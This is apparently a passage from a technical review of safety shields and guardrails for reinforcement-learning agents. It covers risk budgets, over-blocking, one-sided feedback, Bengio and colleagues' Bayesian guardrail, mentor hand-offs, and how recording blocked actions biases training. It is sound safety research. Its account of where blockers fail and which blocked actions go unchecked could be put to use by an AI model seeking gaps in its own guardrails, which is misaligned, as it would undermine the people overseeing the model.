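Jansen and colleagues knew about this weakness. They considered computing each action's risk on the assumption that the agent makes the worst possible choices afterwards, and blocking any action whose risk exceeded an absolute limit. That would give a real guarantee, but it might be too restrictive and could leave the agent with no allowed actions.

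### Per-step limits and total budgets

Suppose a robot can reach its goal in five steps, each with a 1% risk of catastrophe, or by a safe detour of fifteen steps. The short route has a total risk of 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%. A 0.5% limit on the risk of each step forbids the short route, but a 5% limit on total risk allows it.

Raising the limit to 1% per step would allow the short route, but it would also allow fifteen 1% steps in a row, for a total risk of 14%. To keep the total below 5% over fifteen steps, the limit would need to be about 0.34% per step. A per-step limit therefore has to suit the longest task the agent might do, which makes it too strict for short ones. A relative threshold doesn't help here either, because the detour is completely safe and so any δ above zero rules out the short route.

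With a total budget, the shield keeps a running balance. If the robot has a 5% budget and takes a 1% risk, the balance *b* after surviving that step must satisfy 0.01 + 0.99*b* = 0.05, so *b* is 4.04%. After a second such step it is 3.07%, and after a fifth about 0.1%, so the shield would block a sixth.

Even if the budget allows the short route, the detour may be better for the robot. The short route saves ten steps but adds a 4.9% risk, so it is worth taking only if a catastrophe is less than about 200 times as bad as one extra step. Most catastrophes are worse than that, so the detour is usually better and the budget should be far smaller than 5%. Whatever its size, a total budget is still the better kind of limit because it restricts the total risk, which is what the designer cares about.

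Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add the remaining risk budget to the state that the agent observes. With each action, the agent also chooses how much of the budget to give each possible next state. The probability-weighted average of these amounts cannot exceed the remaining budget, and no state can receive less than the lowest risk achievable from it.

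This lets the agent use its budget where it helps most. Suppose the remaining budget is 5%, and the next step leads with equal probability to a corridor with no risk or a bridge with a 10% risk. The agent can allocate nothing to the corridor and 10% to the bridge, which averages 5%. A shield that allocated 5% to each would stop the agent from crossing the bridge. The paper proves that every policy that follows these rules stays within the total limit. It also shows that the best safe policy remains available, apart from a small loss when the shield uses approximate values for the lowest achievable risks.

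The method requires knowing the probabilities that matter for safety. *ProSh* (2025) uses a similar budget without a known model, but its guarantees are approximate. *RECREG* (2026) instead gives each step its own allowance and bounds the total risk by the sum of the allowances. For the short route, five allowances of 1% add up to 5%, slightly above the true risk of 4.9%.

### Why no shield can allow every safe policy

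When the permitted risk is zero, one shield is both safe and as permissive as possible. Heck and colleagues use a five-state counterexample to prove that such a shield does not always exist when the permitted risk is between 0 and 1.

In a version with milder numbers, a coin toss sends an agent into room A or room B. Each room has a safe exit and a shortcut with a 10% risk of catastrophe, and the limit on total risk is 5%. An agent that takes the shortcut only in room A, or only in room B, has a total risk of 5%, because it reaches that room half the time. An agent that takes the shortcut in both rooms has a total risk of 10%.

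If the agent is in room A and proposes the shortcut, the shield cannot observe what the agent would have done in room B. If the shield blocks the shortcut, it interferes with one agent that is safe overall. If it allows the shortcut, it must block the shortcut in room B, which interferes with the other safe agent.

The budget method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoids this problem by having the agent assign each room a budget before the coin toss, which gives the shield the information it would otherwise lack. An agent that wants the shortcut in room A gives that room a budget of 10% and gives room B nothing. The method is hard to add to a finished agent that only outputs actions, because the agent must also be able to set these budgets.

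Without a commitment, the shield has to assume something about what the agent would have done elsewhere. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes the agent would have acted as safely as possible. It never blocks a safe policy, but in the example it allows both shortcuts and exceeds the limit. Their pessimistic shield assumes the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible, so it always respects the limit but blocks both shortcuts.

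The paper calls a shield between these extremes saturated if it is safe but allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. In the example, one saturated shield allows the shortcut only in room A and another allows it only in room B. Neither is more permissive than the other, so the designer has to decide which actions are most worth keeping.

The paper's practical method uses a log of the agent's past choices, each recorded with the history that led to it, to decide what the shield should allow. It starts with the strictest shield and goes through the log in order. For each choice, it computes the worst total risk the shield would permit if it allowed that choice too. If the total stays within the limit, the shield allows the choice from then on. The order matters because an unimportant choice early in the log can use up allowed risk that a more useful later choice needed.

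The method can also run while the agent is working, by updating the shield after each episode. The shield then blocks a new choice the first time the agent proposes it, even if the choice is safe, and may allow it in the next episode. Updating during an episode would remove the delay but also the guarantee. In the example, the shield would allow the shortcut in whichever room the agent entered, and the total risk would be 10% again.

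### How much these shields allowed

Heck and colleagues compared their shields in four simulated tasks: a slippery corridor with a pit, two drone deliveries, and a device that has to serve requests before its battery runs out. The table shows the results for a greedy agent, which ignored safety, when the permitted total risk was 20%. The percentage under each shield is the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

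| Task | Risk with no shield | Zero-risk shield | Local threshold | Built from logs | Built from logs, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 2.0% | 73.5% | 96.8% | 73.5% |
| Battery | 47.9% | 77.1% | 100% (limit broken) | 90.8% | 92.4% |
| Smaller drone task | 24.0% | 20.7% | 100% (limit broken) | 65.6% | 23.9% |
| Larger drone task | 91.2% | 16.0% | 91.5% | 74.3% | 16.0% |

In the corridor, the agent stayed within the limit without a shield, yet the zero-risk shield blocked 98% of its choices. All four tasks had a policy with no risk, so the relative threshold of Jansen and colleagues also blocked every risky choice. The local threshold in the table is a variant that limits the amount of added risk rather than the ratio. It often blocked either as much as the zero-risk shield or nothing. In the larger drone task, it allowed more than the log-built shield and stayed within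 the limit, but it doesn't guarantee that the limit will be met.

A stricter limit can reduce permissiveness sharply. In the corridor, the log-built shield allowed 96.8% of choices at a 20% limit but only 20.2% at a 10% limit. This fairly small change in the limit had such a large effect because the greedy agent's own risk was 12.5%, between the two limits.

The last column shows the effect of removing the shield's memory, so that it makes the same decision in a given state no matter how the agent got there. In the earlier example with two optional risks, a shield with memory can allow the second risk to an agent that skipped the first, while a shield without memory has to forbid one of the two risks to every agent. In the smaller drone task, removing memory cut the share of allowed choices from 65.6% to 23.9%.

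Memory did not always make a shield more permissive. With an agent that acted at random in the battery task and a limit of 5%, the shield without memory allowed 98.9% of choices, while the shield with memory allowed 84.1%. A shield without memory learns faster from a log because approving an action in a state approves it for every history that leads to that state. A random agent probably repeats the same history so rarely that the shield with memory had little data to learn from.

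These percentages count allowed choices and don't measure how well the agents did their tasks. The tasks were also small, with at most about 87,000 states.

### What shrinks the allowed set

A shield built on a coarse abstraction guards against events that cannot happen. In the water tank, the shield blocks the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres because the inflow might be 2 litres per second. If the designer knew that the inflow was always 1 litre per second, opening the valve could add only 3 litres, and the agent could safely open it at any level up to 96 litres.

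Abstractions also merge states that differ in safety, the problem Mootz and colleagues measured in camera-based filters. In another experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield for a simulated car received only a signal of whether a wall was within 60 pixels on a given side. The car moved 3 pixels per step and could turn 7.5 degrees, so, ignoring its own size, it needed roughly 23 pixels to turn parallel to a wall ahead. A shield given the exact distance could have waited much longer before intervening.

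Errors in the model's probabilities have a similar effect if the designer allows for them. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate the probabilities from trials and compute a range for each one that very probably contains the true value. Their shield uses the worst value in every range. At 95% confidence, their formula gives an upper limit of 31% on the failure rate of an action that never failed in ten trials, and 0.37% for one that never failed in a thousand. The limit never reaches zero, so data alone cannot show that an action is completely safe.

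When risks are estimated from tests, a shield is most likely to wrongly block actions whose true risk is just under its budget. In the five-step example, suppose the designer tests each step 1,000 times and sees ten failures, matching the true rate of 1%. The upper limit on each step's risk is then about 1.8%, so the worst-case total is 8.8% and a shield with a 5% budget blocks the short route. The true total is only just below 5%, so showing that the route fits the budget would take around 900,000 trials of each step. If the true risk were 0.5% per step, about 1,500 trials of each would be enough.

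In their experiments, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues took between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. With very few samples, they sometimes could not construct a shield because no policy met the safety requirement in the worst case. With more samples, the shield blocked less, and the agent's reward came close to what it could earn with a known model.

The experiments also included a shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact. It often earned high rewards, but with small or moderate samples it frequently failed to meet the safety requirement. Ignoring model error therefore makes a shield more permissive partly because it allows actions it should have blocked. The robust shields met the requirement in every test, but each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so the evidence for their safety comes mainly from the proof.

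A shield also becomes more permissive when it calculates risk over a shorter period. Jansen and colleagues looked only ten steps ahead, because over an unlimited period the probability of an accident is often 100% and errors in the model accumulate. In Pac-Man, ten steps was too short to stop three or four ghosts from gradually surrounding the player, since each move looked acceptable until escape was impossible.

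These difficulties are much greater for an agent that runs commands on the open internet. Nobody could list all the states of that environment, let alone estimate the probabilities, so a developer would have to use a very coarse abstraction or go back to a trained classifier.

### Removing actions that cannot be optimal

Permissiveness measures how many actions a shield leaves available, regardless of how good they are. *Safety through Permissibility* (Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu, 2024) deliberately makes a shield less permissive by blocking actions that cannot lead to the best possible result, as well as unsafe ones. This did not hurt the agents' performance, so having fewer choices does not always lower performance.

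The method assumes that actions have predictable results and that any unsafe action earns the lowest possible reward and ends the episode. Unsafe actions are therefore never optimal, so one set of rules can cover both them and other actions that cannot be optimal. The designer writes these rules by hand, and they don't need to cover every situation. In a game of balancing a pole on a cart, for example, once the pole is more than 3 degrees from upright, the shield blocks moving the cart in the direction opposite to the pole's fall.

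The shielded agent learned this game in 200 episodes, while an unshielded one had still not mastered it after 500. In a driving task, the shield blocked steering further outwards once the car was more than halfway from the centre of the road to the edge. The shielded agent learned that task in 40 episodes, while an unshielded one struggled to find a solution. The difference was smaller in the video game FlappyBird, where the shielded agent needed 1,550 episodes and the unshielded one needed 1,750.

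Removing actions can't make a better policy available, so the shield didn't raise the best achievable score. If it removes only actions that the best policy doesn't need, it doesn't lower that score either, and the agent has fewer bad options to try. Blocking a harmless but poor action still counts as a false positive, but *g* is zero or negative if the replacement is at least as good.

Removing choices doesn't guarantee better performance. In FlappyBird, a conventional shield computed in advance prevented every unsafe action, but its agent never learned to play. An agent with another shield, which simulated the results of each action, learned fastest but had a lower final score than the unshielded agent.

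The gains may also come more from the designer's knowledge than from having fewer choices, because a rule such as "don't steer towards the edge" gives the agent part of the solution. Abel and colleagues' method of removing poor actions has the same problem.

The safety guarantee is weaker too. Politowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their shield protects the agent for only one step at a time, so it can't save a car that starts to turn too late. They say the shield interferes minimally, but it doesn't in the sense used by Alshiekh and colleagues, whose shields block an action only if it could endanger safety.

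Whether an action is useless also depends on the reward. The driving task did not reward speed and penalised the agent only for leaving the road, so staying away from the edge did not lower its reward. If the task had rewarded fast lap times, the same rule might have blocked the fastest line through a bend, and the agent would never have learned that this line was faster.

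## What the agent cannot discover when safe actions are blocked

When a blocker stops an action, nobody finds out whether the action would have been safe. The agent gets no reward from it, so it never learns that the action was good, and the developer gets no evidence that the block was a mistake. When the blocker misses a dangerous action, somebody will probably notice the resulting accident, so misses tend to get corrected, while a wrong block can remain for as long as the blocker is in use.

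### One-sided feedback

The standard model of this problem comes from *Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000). A learner sees apples one at a time and decides whether to taste or discard each one. Tasting a rotten apple is a mistake, and so is discarding a good one, but the learner finds out whether an apple was rotten only by tasting it. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, give the example of a spam filter. People seldom check their spam folders, so the filter rarely gets feedback when it puts a good message there. Likewise, if a prison holds someone because he is predicted to reoffend, nobody learns whether he would have.

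Suppose a learner that is told whether each apple is good or rotten tastes at most *B* rotten apples and discards at most *G* good ones. Raman and colleagues report that the method in the 2000 paper converts any such learner into one that works with one-sided feedback and makes, on average, at most *B* + 2√(*TG*) mistakes over *T* apples.

The square root comes from the need to test. Suppose the learner tastes a small share *r* of the apples it would otherwise discard. These tests cause at most *rT* mistakes. Each wrong belief about good apples leads to about 1/*r* wrong discards before a test corrects it, so *G* wrong beliefs lead to about *G*/*r*. The total, *rT* + *G*/*r*, is smallest when *r* = √(*G*/*T*), where it equals 2√(*TG*). If *B* and *G* are both 10 and there are 10,000 apples, the learner makes at most 20 mistakes with full feedback and about 640 with one-sided feedback, where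 it tastes about 3% of the apples it would otherwise discard.

A blocker tests its judgment by letting through an action that it flags as catastrophic. If a catastrophe is a million times as bad as a wrong block, the same calculation makes the best testing rate a thousand times lower, or about 0.003% of flagged actions. This assumes that every flagged action really is catastrophic. If only one in 5,000 is, the best rate is about 70 times higher, but still only about 0.2%. A developer who fears a severe catastrophe therefore has little hope of correcting wrong blocks by experiment.

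The number of mistakes a learner makes depends heavily on what it knows in advance. If it knows that exactly one kind of apple is rotten, out of an unlimited number of kinds, it can taste everything until it meets that kind, and it makes only one mistake. If it knows that exactly one kind is good, it still makes only one mistake with full feedback, but Raman and colleagues prove that with one-sided feedback the expected number of mistakes grows with the square root of the number of apples. A blocker that permits only a short list of approved actions is closer to this second case than one that forbids a few listed dangers, which is closer to the first, although its one mistake may be a catastrophe.

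Newer algorithms choose their tests more carefully. *Efficient Algorithms for Contextual Apple Tasting with Log-Loss* uses the uncertainty of each prediction to balance exploration against caution. But the learner still gets a label only when it accepts. Other methods get the label without running the action. Google replayed its drivers' interventions in a simulator, and a human reviewer can go through a log of blocked commands. Both methods find wrong blocks, but only as reliably as the simulator or reviewer can judge the action.

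### Routes that stay closed

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the blocker wrongly forbids 5% of safe steps, always the same ones. The blocker allows all 20 steps with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. In the other 64% of cases, the agent can never complete the task with those steps, however often it tries.

Having several routes helps. If there are three, each with 20 steps and independent errors, at least one is open about 74% of the time. Reaching 99% would take eleven such routes. But routes usually overlap. If the three routes share their first ten steps, the chance that at least one is open drops to 56%. And if every way of finishing a job requires writing to the same server, and the blocker forbids that, extra routes make no difference.

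The same 5% error rate does much less harm if the errors vary between attempts. An agent that can repeat a blocked step needs, on average, about 21 attempts to get through 20 steps. Even if every block sends it back to the start, it needs fewer than three runs on average to finish. A developer who measures only the false-positive rate would see 5% in every case.

When a blocker consistently forbids a safe action, it also prevents the agent from discovering anything reachable only through that action. If it wrongly forbids the third step of an unexplored twenty-step route, the agent learns nothing about the remaining seventeen steps or the reward at the end. The agent may then settle for a worse route, and its success rate may not reveal the problem. If the fastest route is blocked but a slower one is open, the agent still completes the task, so its success rate looks perfect.

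### Widening the allowed set

A blocker can correct some wrong blocks without testing actions that might be dangerous, if evidence about one action also applies to similar ones. It starts from a few actions known to be safe and allows a new action only when the evidence so far rules out danger.

Suppose a robot arm moving at 10 cm per second stops 6 cm short of a person's hand. Its engineers know that each extra centimetre per second uses up at most 2 cm of that margin, so any speed up to 13 cm per second is safe. The arm tries 13 cm per second. If it still stops 4 cm short, it can go up to 15, and so on until the margin is almost gone.

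If the engineers had been more cautious and assumed that each extra centimetre per second could use up 4 cm of margin, the first increase would have been to 11.5 cm per second instead of 13. The arm would then need more trials to reach nearly the same range of speeds. Measurement error has a more lasting effect. If the sensor can be off by 1 cm, the arm has to stop speeding up once the measured margin falls to 1 cm, so it never gets to use the last few safe speeds.

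The method needs a safe starting point, a limit on how quickly the margin can shrink, and a way to measure that margin. An agent that observes only "accident" or "no accident" gets no warning as it approaches the boundary.

Some safe actions stay out of reach even when all of this holds. If the arm shakes dangerously at speeds between 20 and 25 but runs smoothly between 25 and 30, the blocker can never clear the faster range, because the arm would have to pass through unsafe speeds to reach it. An agent that moves around can also face places it cannot leave. A rover might be able to drive safely into a crater but not climb out. Unless it can establish from the rim that the crater floor is safe, it has to stay out and will never discover anything valuable there.

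It is unclear which actions should count as similar when an agent writes commands. A command that deletes one folder may differ by a single character from one that deletes the whole disk, so a thousand safe deletions are little evidence that the next will be safe.

### The exploding bandit

Evidence about one action can also inform predictions about another if a single theory explains both. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail based on this idea. The guardrail assigns a probability to each theory in a set of theories about how the world works, and updates these probabilities as evidence comes in. It blocks an action if the risk under any sufficiently plausible theory is above a threshold *C*.

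A parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets how plausible a theory must be for the guardrail to consider it. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the running total of probabilities up to and including that theory. It keeps only the most probable theory when α is 1, but when α is close to 0 it can block an action because of even a far-fetched theory.

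The researchers tested this on a bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several actions with unknown rewards. This bandit had ten actions and lasted up to 25 steps. Each action had ten features, and its average reward depended on which were valuable, so the agent could learn something about the other actions by trying one. The bandit exploded and ended the episode if a reward exceeded a fixed limit. This made the most rewarding actions the most dangerous, much as a company's profits may conflict with safety.

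They ran 10,000 episodes at each setting, with these results:

| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true theory | Near zero at low *C*, frequent at *C* = 0.1 | Generally higher than with averaged theories at larger *C* |
| Averages over all theories | Zero at low *C*, frequent at larger *C* | Generally lower than with the true theory at larger *C* |
| Plausible theories, α near 1 | Frequent, because it rarely blocks | Rises with risk at first, then falls at *C* = 0.1 as early deaths cut episodes short |
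| Plausible theories, middling α | Similar to averaging, sometimes higher | Similar to averaging, sometimes lower |
| Plausible theories, α near 0 | Low | Low, because it blocks almost everything |

Even the guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths at *C* = 0.1, because it limited only the risk of each step. Bengio and colleagues note that 25 steps with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of dying.

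A guardrail cautious enough to come with a guarantee can stop the agent from learning. The paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always stays in the set of plausible ones, as long as α is smaller than δ times the true theory's starting probability. The experiment had 1,024 theories, all equally likely at the start, so for 95% confidence α has to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.005%. At that setting, any theory with a probability of at least 0.005% can block an action. The guardrail blocked nearly everything in this range, and if it blocked every action, the episode ended and the agent learned nothing more.

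More evidence may not unblock a safe action, which Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem. Some simple theories might fit all the data, however much there is, and still wrongly predict that the action would cause harm. If the agent could refute such a theory only by taking the blocked action, the block would be permanent.

### What caution costs in the long run

Learning theorists use regret to measure the reward an agent loses while exploring, compared with always taking the best action. The amount of regret that caution adds depends on whether the agent can eventually test the alternatives.

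Suppose a company's default action earns $100 a day, and the company wants its total earnings never to fall more than 10% below what the default would have earned. A new action might earn nothing. After *t* days, *k* of them spent on the new action, the company can be sure of only 100(*t* − *k*) dollars, which must be at least 90*t*. So *k* can be at most a tenth of *t*, which allows one trial every ten days.

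If the new action really earns $120 and it takes 50 trials to establish this, the company switches on day 500 instead of day 50. The caution costs it $20 a day for 450 days, or $9,000. With a 5% limit, the switch would come on day 1,000 and the cost would be $19,000. In both cases the loss stops once the company switches. If a blocker forbids the new action permanently, the company loses $20 a day for as long as it operates.

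The gradual approach works here because later earnings can make up for a bad trial. An agent can't use accumulated good results to justify testing an action that might kill someone, because nothing makes up for a death.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows how serious the conflict is. It considers agents that, in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, eventually do as well as is still possible from their current position. An agent stuck in a trap therefore counts as optimal if it does the best it can inside the trap.

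An agent with this guarantee has to keep trying everything, because it can never rule out that a neglected plan would earn more. If one of those plans has even a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent each time, enough repetitions make destruction practically certain. The theorem is that any given event, including the agent's destruction, will with probability 1 either happen or become impossible for the agent to bring about. In the second case, the paper calls the agent "incapacitated".

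The theorem assumes "No Heaven", meaning that the agent can't end up with close to the maximum reward forever. If it could, it would have no reason to go on exploring. The result applies only to agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance, so an agent that starts with reliable knowledge of what is deadly can avoid that result. The theorem also describes what happens over unlimited time, and an agent that works for a month may well survive.

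A perfect blocker would make it impossible for the agent to destroy itself, so by Cohen and colleagues' definition it would incapacitate the agent. They defend this odd-sounding use of the term with the example of mental hospitals, where staff know that a pen gives a patient the capacity to destroy himself. But taking away the pen also stops the patient from writing letters. A blocked agent loses less if its blocker can forbid only the dangerous uses of something and allow the rest.

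### Asking for help

An agent can avoid dangerous experiments by leaving them to someone who knows better. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by handing control to a mentor. It is more likely to do this when it expects to learn more from watching. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of handing over control falls to zero. In a simple simulated environment where some mistakes were permanent, Mentee outperformed both its weak mentor and earlier agents designed to be asymptotically optimal.

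A mentor can help overcome one-sided feedback by taking actions that the agent is forbidden to take. If a blocker wrongly forbids a command and an engineer then runs it without trouble, both the agent and the blocker can learn from the result. But this corrects only the wrong blocks on actions that the mentor happens to try. A guarantee of matching a human mentor is also weak for a very capable agent, which may be able to achieve far more than the mentor.

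Plaut and colleagues, who count only survival as payoff, have the agent ask for help instead of trying everything. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) have a safe mentor take control when the value the agent predicts for its own future falls below a fixed threshold. Real rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a large negative reward is also possible. Once it has got used to high rewards, it avoids novel schemes that might lead to the negative one. The better the agent is already doing, the less inclined it will be to explore, because it has more to lose.

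Mentoring also takes a lot of human time. The 2017 Atari study required over four hours of human attention for one simple game. Asking for help is practical only if the agent soon asks much less often, as Mentee does in the long run.

### Shields that learn from experience

A shield that starts with a poor model can improve it while the agent is working. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues tested this in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026). Their shield started with the set of states that could follow each action, but not how likely each one was. It estimated the probabilities from the agent's experience, by default updating every 1,000 episodes, and usually used the worst-case values within the range the data allowed.

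If the data put an action's risk between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a worst-case shield blocks the action and an optimistic shield allows it. If the true risk is 12%, the worst-case shield is wrong to block the action, and will keep blocking it unless the agent gathers more data on it. The shield treats an untried action much like one that has proved dangerous. The researchers found that this could keep an agent out of large parts of an environment, including safe ones.

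They solved the problem by letting the agent ignore the shield occasionally. On 5% of steps it picked an action at random from all those available, including blocked ones. When they restricted these random choices to allowed actions, the agent stopped exploring once it had one acceptable route. That hardly mattered in some environments, where the first route was good enough, but in two of the five the agent missed better routes. These were "antlion", in which an ant has to get round a predator, and "gravity", in which a craft visits checkpoints near a gravity well.

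The visits recorded in one antlion run show that some shields sharply narrowed exploration. Agents with no shield, or with a shield that used the true probabilities, moved around freely near their paths. Agents with worst-case shields reached the goal along a few narrow paths. An agent whose shield used a single best estimate of each probability instead of a range hardly left the starting area.

A blocker that treats everything unfamiliar as dangerous can increase risk as well as reduce reward. In an aircraft-avoidance task, the agent found a mediocre route early and gathered a lot of data on it. The route then looked safer than the unexplored alternatives, so the shield kept the agent on it even though a safer one may have existed. Optimistic shields let the agent explore more.

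Before the first update, almost every action looked too dangerous, so the shield mostly fell back on allowing actions close to the safest one available. The first update changed the rules abruptly, and the agent's reward fell in three of the five environments, then recovered as the agent adapted. The table shows the final reward and the share of unsafe episodes in three of the environments for different gaps between updates, averaged over 100 runs.

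| Episodes between updates | Antlion | Sinkholes | Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | −10.74, 9.7% | 78.71, 5.4% | −2.32, 0.0% |
| 500 | −10.46, 11.0% | 84.78, 4.1% | 2.95, 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 5.27, 4.5% | 57.05, 3.6% | 8.27, 3.9% |
| 2,000 | 6.06, 4.0% | 57.93, 3.6% | 12.92, 8.2% |

In antlion, frequent updates reduced both reward and safety, perhaps because the shield became fixed on a route based on very little data. In gravity, longer intervals between updates raised both reward and risk. In sinkholes, where the agent has to avoid holes on the way to several goals, updating every 500 episodes gave the highest reward. Brorholt and colleagues concluded that no single interval suits every environment, so a developer would have to find a suitable one by trial and error, which is a problem if the errors are dangerous.

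Letting the agent ignore its shield on some steps is like tasting suspicious apples, because the agent can learn which blocked actions are safe only by risking the harmful ones. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real aircraft any of those random actions could cause the catastrophe the shield is meant to prevent.

### When blocking helps exploration

An accurate blocker can speed up learning. In June 2026, Pranger and Könighofer published *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, which reports experiments in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds where an agent walks to a goal. They generated each shield's model automatically from the environment, so the shield had the correct rules and probabilities from the start.

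In the first world, the agent crossed slippery tiles beside lava. It earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for falling in. The researchers tried shields that limited the risk to 1% and to 0.1%. With either shield, the agent earned a high reward early in training and seldom fell in. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training.

The second world had an opponent who patrolled a fixed route and caught the agent if they met. The shield allowed no risk and assumed that the opponent might do anything, but the agent still quickly learned to reach the goal. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent reliably, and its reward stayed low. Pranger and Könighofer suggest that the shielded agent can concentrate on the task because it doesn't have to learn by trial and error how to avoid being caught.

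These experiments used small worlds and five training runs for each setting, and the shielded agents started with knowledge that the others had to acquire. The results show what a blocker can do with an exact model, but they provide little evidence about blockers without one. They are still consistent with the 2017 Atari study, in which the blocked agents also seemed to learn faster, and with the bandit experiment, in which frequent early deaths left the riskiest agents less time to earn rewards.

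A calculation shows both effects. Suppose an agent must complete 20 steps and, while it is still exploring, has a 10% chance of a fatal mistake at each one. Without a blocker, it finishes on about 12% of attempts. With a perfect blocker, it finishes on the first attempt. If the blocker stops every fatal mistake but also has a 5% chance of permanently forbidding each safe step, the agent has a 36% chance of finishing on the first attempt and otherwise never finishes.

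The imperfect blocker therefore triples the chance of success on the first attempt. By the fourth attempt, the unblocked agent is ahead, with a 40% chance of having reached the end at least once, and by the twentieth its chance is over 90%. Blocking would therefore appear to help exploration in a short experiment but hurt it in a long one. But the unblocked agent dies on nearly nine out of ten attempts while exploring, so outside a simulator it would rarely get a fourth attempt.

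## How wrong blocks distort what the agent learns

After every step, including a blocked one, the training algorithm stores the state, an action, the reward and the next state, and later adjusts the agent to fit these records. If a blocker replaces the agent's action with another, the developer has to decide which of the two to record, and with what reward. A poor choice can teach the agent to avoid a good action that the blocker usually allows.

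### Four ways to record a block

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares four ways to record a step in which the agent's proposed action was replaced. The record can contain the proposed action with the reward that the replacement earned, the replacement with that reward, or the proposed action with that reward minus a penalty. The fourth option stores two records, one for the replacement and one for the penalised proposal.

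Suppose an agent can propose action L, which is worth 1, or action R, which is worth 0.6. Both are safe, but the blocker wrongly stops L 20% of the time, at random, and carries out R instead. Proposing L is therefore worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.92, on average. The table shows what the agent would learn from each kind of record.

| Record after a block | Estimated worth of L | Effect on a policy gradient |
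|---|---|---|
| L, with R's reward | 0.92 | Unbiased while the blocker stays the same |
| R, with R's reward | 1 | Biased, because the policy didn't choose R |
| L, with R's reward minus a penalty of 2 | 0.52 | Unbiased, but for a goal that includes the penalty |
| Both R with its reward and L with the penalty | 0.52 | Biased by the extra records of R, and the goal includes the penalty |

The middle column applies to agents that estimate the value of each action and pick the one with the highest estimate. In the first row, the agent treats the blocker as part of its environment, and 0.92 is the right figure for deciding what to propose. But that figure depends on the blocker as well as the action. If the blocker always stopped L, the estimate would fall to 0.6. If the developer then corrected the blocker, L would be worth 1 again, but the estimate would stay at 0.6 until the agent happened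 to try L.

In the second row, the agent learns the true value of L but overestimates the value of proposing it. This does no harm here because L is still the better proposal. But if the blocker stopped L 80% of the time and the replacement was worth only 0.2, proposing L would be worth 0.36, which is less than R. The agent would keep proposing L because its estimate for L would still be 1.

The last column applies to policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. In their simplest form, they make each recorded action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. This works only if the recorded actions are the ones the policy chose. If the agent proposes L with probability *p* and the record shows whichever action was carried out, L appears with probability 0.8*p* and R with probability 1 − 0.8*p*. R therefore gets credit for steps on which the agent proposed L. The average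 update towards L is proportional to

0.8*p*(1 − *p*) × 1 − (1 − 0.8*p*)*p* × 0.6 = *p*(0.2 − 0.32*p*).

This is zero when *p* is 0.625. The agent settles on proposing L about 63% of the time, although it should always propose L, and earns 0.80 per step instead of 0.92. Most modern methods compare each reward with an average before making the update, which changes the size and direction of the error but doesn't remove it.

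On-policy algorithms need data from the current policy, while off-policy algorithms can learn from another policy's actions. Krasowski and colleagues recommend recording the replacement action only with off-policy algorithms. In their experiments, recording it clearly hurt PPO, a widely used on-policy algorithm.

### When a penalty drives out the better action

If the blocker stops L by mistake, an agent trained with penalties is penalized for a good action. Even with the wrong blocks, L is worth 0.92 and R only 0.60. But a penalty of *c* reduces the value of proposing L to 0.92 − 0.2*c*. At *c* = 2 this is 0.52, so the agent switches to R. The break-even penalty is 1.6.

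More generally, if the blocker wrongly stops L with probability *f* and the replacement is as good as R, the agent keeps proposing L only if

*c* < (1 − *f*)(value of L − value of R)/*f*.

The agent tolerates a penalty of up to 7.6 if *f* is 5%, but only 0.4 if *f* is 50%, so a less accurate blocker needs a smaller penalty.

In this example, the wrong blocks themselves lower the average reward from 1 to 0.92. Once the agent gives up on L, it earns 0.6, so the loss is five times as large. The wrong blocks also stop, because the agent no longer proposes the action that triggered them. A developer who looked only at the number of blocks would conclude that the agent and the blocker were working well together.

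A penalty below the break-even point can still mislead an agent that has little data. At *c* = 1, L is worth 0.72 on average, compared with 0.6 for R. But each trial of L yields either 1 or −0.4, so there is a 32% chance that the average after ten trials is below 0.6. An agent that chose between them at that point would abandon L. Without a penalty, ten trials of L could not average less than R.

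Much of this depends on the blocks being unpredictable. Suppose the blocker always stops L in a recognisable fifth of situations and never elsewhere. The agent can learn to propose R in those situations and L in the rest, which earns it 0.92 on average and avoids the penalty, however large it is. The penalty does harm when the agent can't tell which proposals the blocker will stop, perhaps because the blocker is erratic or uses information the agent doesn't have.

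The penalty also doesn't need to match the harm of a catastrophe. If the blocker always replaces a catastrophic action with R, proposing the catastrophic action earns R's reward minus the penalty, while proposing R earns the same reward without the penalty. Even a tiny penalty therefore makes R the better proposal. But blockers sometimes miss, and a larger penalty may teach the agent to stop proposing catastrophic actions sooner. If 1% of these proposals get through, an agent that makes a thousand of them causes ten catastrophes on average.

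### How the avoidance spreads

Most agents use a neural network to estimate the value of each action, and an update for one state also changes the estimates for similar states. A penalty for a blocked action can therefore make the agent less likely to take that action in states where the blocker would allow it.

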